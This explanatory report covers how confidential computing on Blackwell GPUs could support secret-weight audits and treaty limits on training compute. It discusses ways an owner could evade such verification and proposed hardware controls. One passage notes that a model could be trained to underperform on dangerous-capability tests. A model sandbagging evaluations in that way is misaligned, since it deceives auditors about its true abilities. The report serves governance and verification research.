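The testing claim is the closest to practical use. Suppose an auditor has a secret set of questions and a developer has secret weights. The auditor doesn't want the developer to train the model on the questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. On a Blackwell server, they could proceed as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the source code of a small CVM image and agree on its hash.
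2. The CVM starts, creates a key pair and puts the public key in its CPU report.
3. Each side checks the CPU and GPU reports. The developer then encrypts the weights for the CVM, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions.
4. The CVM decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps the test program from interfering with the rest of the CVM.
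5. The CVM publishes the score in a signed statement that includes the hashes, then shuts down.

The public learns the model's hash, the test's hash, and the model's score on that test. The developer can accept a test program they haven't seen because the CVM releases so little information. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place carries about ten bits, which is far too little to reveal the weights.

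Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this kind. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without GPU access. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that they compressed to four bits per weight, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they also ran the model without an enclave and ran an uncompressed version on a GPU:

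| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | Nvidia L40S GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the hourly price because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. By the paper's figures, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio is for the CPU without an enclave.

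Compression probably explains most of the lower accuracy. This is a problem for the audit because the auditor may test a compressed model while customers use the original. In the paper's design, an enclave can do the compression and sign a statement linking the two versions. The statement shows where the compressed model came from, but the 7.5-point gap on knowledge questions suggests that the compressed model's score is only a rough guide to the original's.

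A Blackwell server would remove the need to compress most models. Schnabl and colleagues left a GPU version for future work and expected its overhead to be "as small as 5×". That now looks pessimistic, since adapted software usually loses a few percent of its speed on Blackwell. A CVM can also now use eight B200s, although Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential GPUs couldn't work together. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit.

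The final stage of the prototype's design connects the score to the model that customers use. A second enclave serves the model only if the model's hash matches the audited one, and it signs each answer together with the audit result. A developer who serves the model outside a TEE can't offer this evidence.

The score may also be misleading even if nobody tampered with the test, because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls detecting this a "very difficult" and still open problem. Attestation can prove that the CVM calculated the score correctly, but not that the model performed as well as it could.

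### Why a limit on training is harder to check

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations. A GPU might do 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a plausible round figure for a B200, so a run at the limit would take:

*10²⁵ / 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, or about 116,000 GPU-days*

One CVM with eight GPUs would need about 40 years. Any run near the limit therefore has to use many CVMs, each with its own reports. Those reports contain no count of operations, so an inspector can only calculate the most that the GPUs could have done:

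*C ≤ N × r × t*

Here *N* is the number of GPUs, *r* the operations each can do per second and *t* the time they were available. Suppose a company has 2,000 GPUs and 60 days:

| GPUs | Status | Most they could compute in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Declared, confidential mode on | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 600 | Declared, confidential mode off | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 400 | Undeclared | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2,000 | Total | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |

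The company could have exceeded its limit even though the machines with full reports account for only about half its allowance in the inspector's total. The 600 GPUs with confidential mode off may be able to prove their identity, but without a CVM there is no trustworthy record of the program they ran. The 400 undeclared GPUs provide no evidence.

The company doesn't need to connect all these machines, because it can train on one cluster, save the weights and continue on another. The second cluster's reports might include a hash of the starting weights, but a hash doesn't reveal how much computation went into them. Ansari lists other ways around a limit, such as using a large model to teach a smaller one, or adding weights to a model after its first training run.

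Petrie and colleagues propose signed receipts that travel with the data. If three devices contribute *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to a result, its final receipt records a total of *X + Y + Z*. To protect the developer's secrets, the receipt could show only that the total is below the limit. The devices would have to trace where each intermediate result came from to avoid counting the same work twice. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer might disguise extra computation as ordinary training data.

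Receipts for declared work don't prove that there was no other work. The owner also has to account for the full capacity of every chip, because any gap is either idle time or hidden computation. If an owner with 10,000 GPUs can't explain 5% of the GPUs' time over 60 days, the missing time is enough for 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could keep a count of their receipts that can only go up, so an owner couldn't delete one unnoticed. Blackwell doesn't appear to have such a counter.

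All of this depends on knowing which chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Its search covered only large sites, so a government could find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If each H100 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a hidden site just below that size could reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Better attestation wouldn't expose it, because its owner would never request a report from those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail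 as dangerous training runs get smaller. They think inspectors can still track newly made chips, since only a few companies can make the essential parts.

### When the chip's owner is the suspect

Confidential mode protects a cloud customer from the operator. In verification, an inspector takes the customer's place, and the operator is often the suspect. The owner also has physical access to the servers and a strong reason to attack them.

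Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from Nvidia's threat model, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that TEE makers gave up physical resistance to keep overhead very low. A chip owner with an attestation key stolen as in TEE.fail could sign a report for a compliant CVM that never ran. A cloud customer deceived this way may lose secrets, while an inspector who receives the false report may stop looking.

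Denial of service is also more serious in verification than in the cloud, where Nvidia can reasonably leave it out of its threat model. An owner under inspection could fake an outage to hide a training run, so a treaty would have to treat a refusal to report as a likely violation. Baker and colleagues say nuclear non-proliferation rules already do this.

For a single audit, both sides could guard the server together. Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" in which the inspector supplies and secures the chips while the developer controls what information leaves the room. Such a cluster would suit the test on secret weights, since one server could be enough. It can't replace checks on every large data center, but a treaty could use both.

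For servers that stay with their owner, Ansari argues that hardware only needs to show whether it has been tampered with, because inspectors can visit and check. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. Seals and cameras would help against TEE.fail in particular, because the attacker has to open the server to fit an interposer. But they would have to be in place from the day the owner received the CPU, or the owner could extract its key first.

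### Whether rival states could trust Nvidia

A Chinese inspector who received a report from an American data center would have to trust the root key and mostly closed firmware of Nvidia, an American company. If the US government could make Nvidia certify fake GPUs or sign special firmware, American data centers could report whatever the government wanted. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a treaty partner couldn't rule it out.

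Baker and colleagues suggest giving the inspector authority over which firmware the chips accept. They also suggest that manufacturers disclose their designs, and that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips to see whether they match those designs. Inspectors would have to examine up to about 100 layers per chip, with features a few nanometers across. The inspection might also reveal a flaw that no software update could fix, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

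Such flaws are a realistic concern. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be strong enough for this purpose.

As a cheaper approach, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can accept the result from the hardware it trusts. For the United States and China, this might mean using one Nvidia system and one from Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing for AI chips. An attacker would have to break both systems to deceive both countries, but could steal the weights by breaking either one. The method therefore suits a developer who worries more about a disputed score than about theft.

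### Secrecy makes monitoring harder

Nvidia designed confidential mode to keep operators from learning about a workload, but cloud companies are also well placed to notice forbidden workloads. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The software used measurements of power, the network, and the activity of the chips' cores and memory. Nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work.

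In confidential mode, the operator can still measure power and network traffic but loses most of the data from inside the GPU, including the performance counters. RAND researchers had proposed using these counters to check compliance, according to Ansari. On the H100, the counters already track arithmetic operations and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. The devtools setting restores access to them, but a GPU in that setting fails attestation, so an inspector can't currently get both a valid attestation report and the counter data.

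Secrecy also makes ordinary security work harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a lack of monitoring tools among the barriers to wider use of confidential computing. Another is that companies don't know how to respond to an incident when they can't look inside the TEE. A provider who suspects that a customer is using a rented model for cyberattacks may be able to examine only the timing and amount of traffic.

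A monitor inside the CVM could reduce this conflict. The inspector and the developer could agree on an image containing a program that records training steps and releases only a total. This needs no new hardware, but the image has to stop the developer's code from changing the record. Nvidia could also have the GPU sign a count of its operations at the end of a session. A single total would reveal much less about the customer's program than counters the operator can read continuously.

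### Building limits into the chip

In January 2024, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published studies of ways to build controls into AI chips. Ansari summarizes several proposals from them:

| Proposal | What it would add to a Blackwell GPU | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed counters | A limit on operations that rises only with a new license | The existing counters are for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them |
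| Offline licensing | A drop to 1% of normal performance when a license expires | The licensing authority could disable other countries' chips |
| Fixed set | Fast connections only within an approved group of chips | Developers are learning to train with slower connections |

Offline licensing addresses hidden chips most directly, because a hidden chip would become almost useless without a license. It is also close to the kill switch that China fears and that Nvidia says its chips don't have. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve a restriction, so that no country could impose one alone. That would make abuse harder, but a country outside the group would have little reason to accept the arrangement.

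CNAS discussed limiting the speed of connections outside the approved group to less than 1 GB/s. A Blackwell GPU can exchange data at up to 1,800 GB/s over NVLink, so the limit would seriously slow ordinary training across groups. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over normal internet connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still recommends developing the fixed set and offline licensing now, because both could be ready before more ambitious designs.

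The best-known ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could count operations, sign receipts and, if the parties wanted, block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

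FlexHEG would provide much of what Blackwell lacks, including a signed count of operations, receipts that link machines, and protection from the owner. Its design would be open source, so a rival state could inspect it. But the processor can't determine a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, where the chip can't distinguish a user who wants to fix them from one who wants to exploit them. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the processor out.

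Time is the biggest obstacle. CNAS estimated that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) set a goal of having FlexHEG ready for major data centers by 2027. But in April 2026 Ansari still classified FlexHEG as needing research and development, so it looks very unlikely to meet that goal.

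Petrie and colleagues also describe an interim version that could arrive sooner, which would combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card, locks, seals and cameras. It seems much more realistic for Blackwell servers, though inspectors would have to visit them.

### Checks from outside the chip

Inspectors could also attach their own devices to a data center, so they would not have to trust the AI chips as much. A network tap copies some of the data that machines exchange and compares it with what the declared program should send. At 100 GB/s, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Baker and colleagues think tapping the connections between servers is feasible, but tapping NVLink would be very difficult because it is proprietary and much faster.

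Blackwell's encryption makes taps less useful, since they would record only ciphertext. Baker and colleagues suggest either giving the keys to analysis chips that the owner supervises or leaving confidential mode off during normal work. Leaving it off would expose the model weights to more people, so a treaty that relied on taps could make them easier to steal.

Another method is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training, and the inspector picks some intervals at random and runs them again on a trusted cluster. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the inspector repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

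*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If 5% of the intervals are false, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that each check can recognize a false interval, but GPUs can produce slightly different results from the same program. The inspector therefore has to allow a margin of error, which a cheater might exploit. Repeating declared work also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared.

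*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares these methods with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. They don't depend on trusting Nvidia or any other chipmaker, but they require far too much computation for large-scale training. TEEs are much faster than these proofs. Repeating a sample of the computation takes little compute but gives only statistical evidence.

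Power meters could help find undeclared runs on known chips. If a data center uses much more electricity than its declared work should need, inspectors can ask why. The estimate will be imprecise, so large secret runs will be easier to detect than small ones. Like taps and repeated work, metering depends on knowing where the data center is.

People may be the best source of evidence about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need no new hardware. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a government could use a smaller, closely watched team, and AI may soon do much of the work that now requires so many people.
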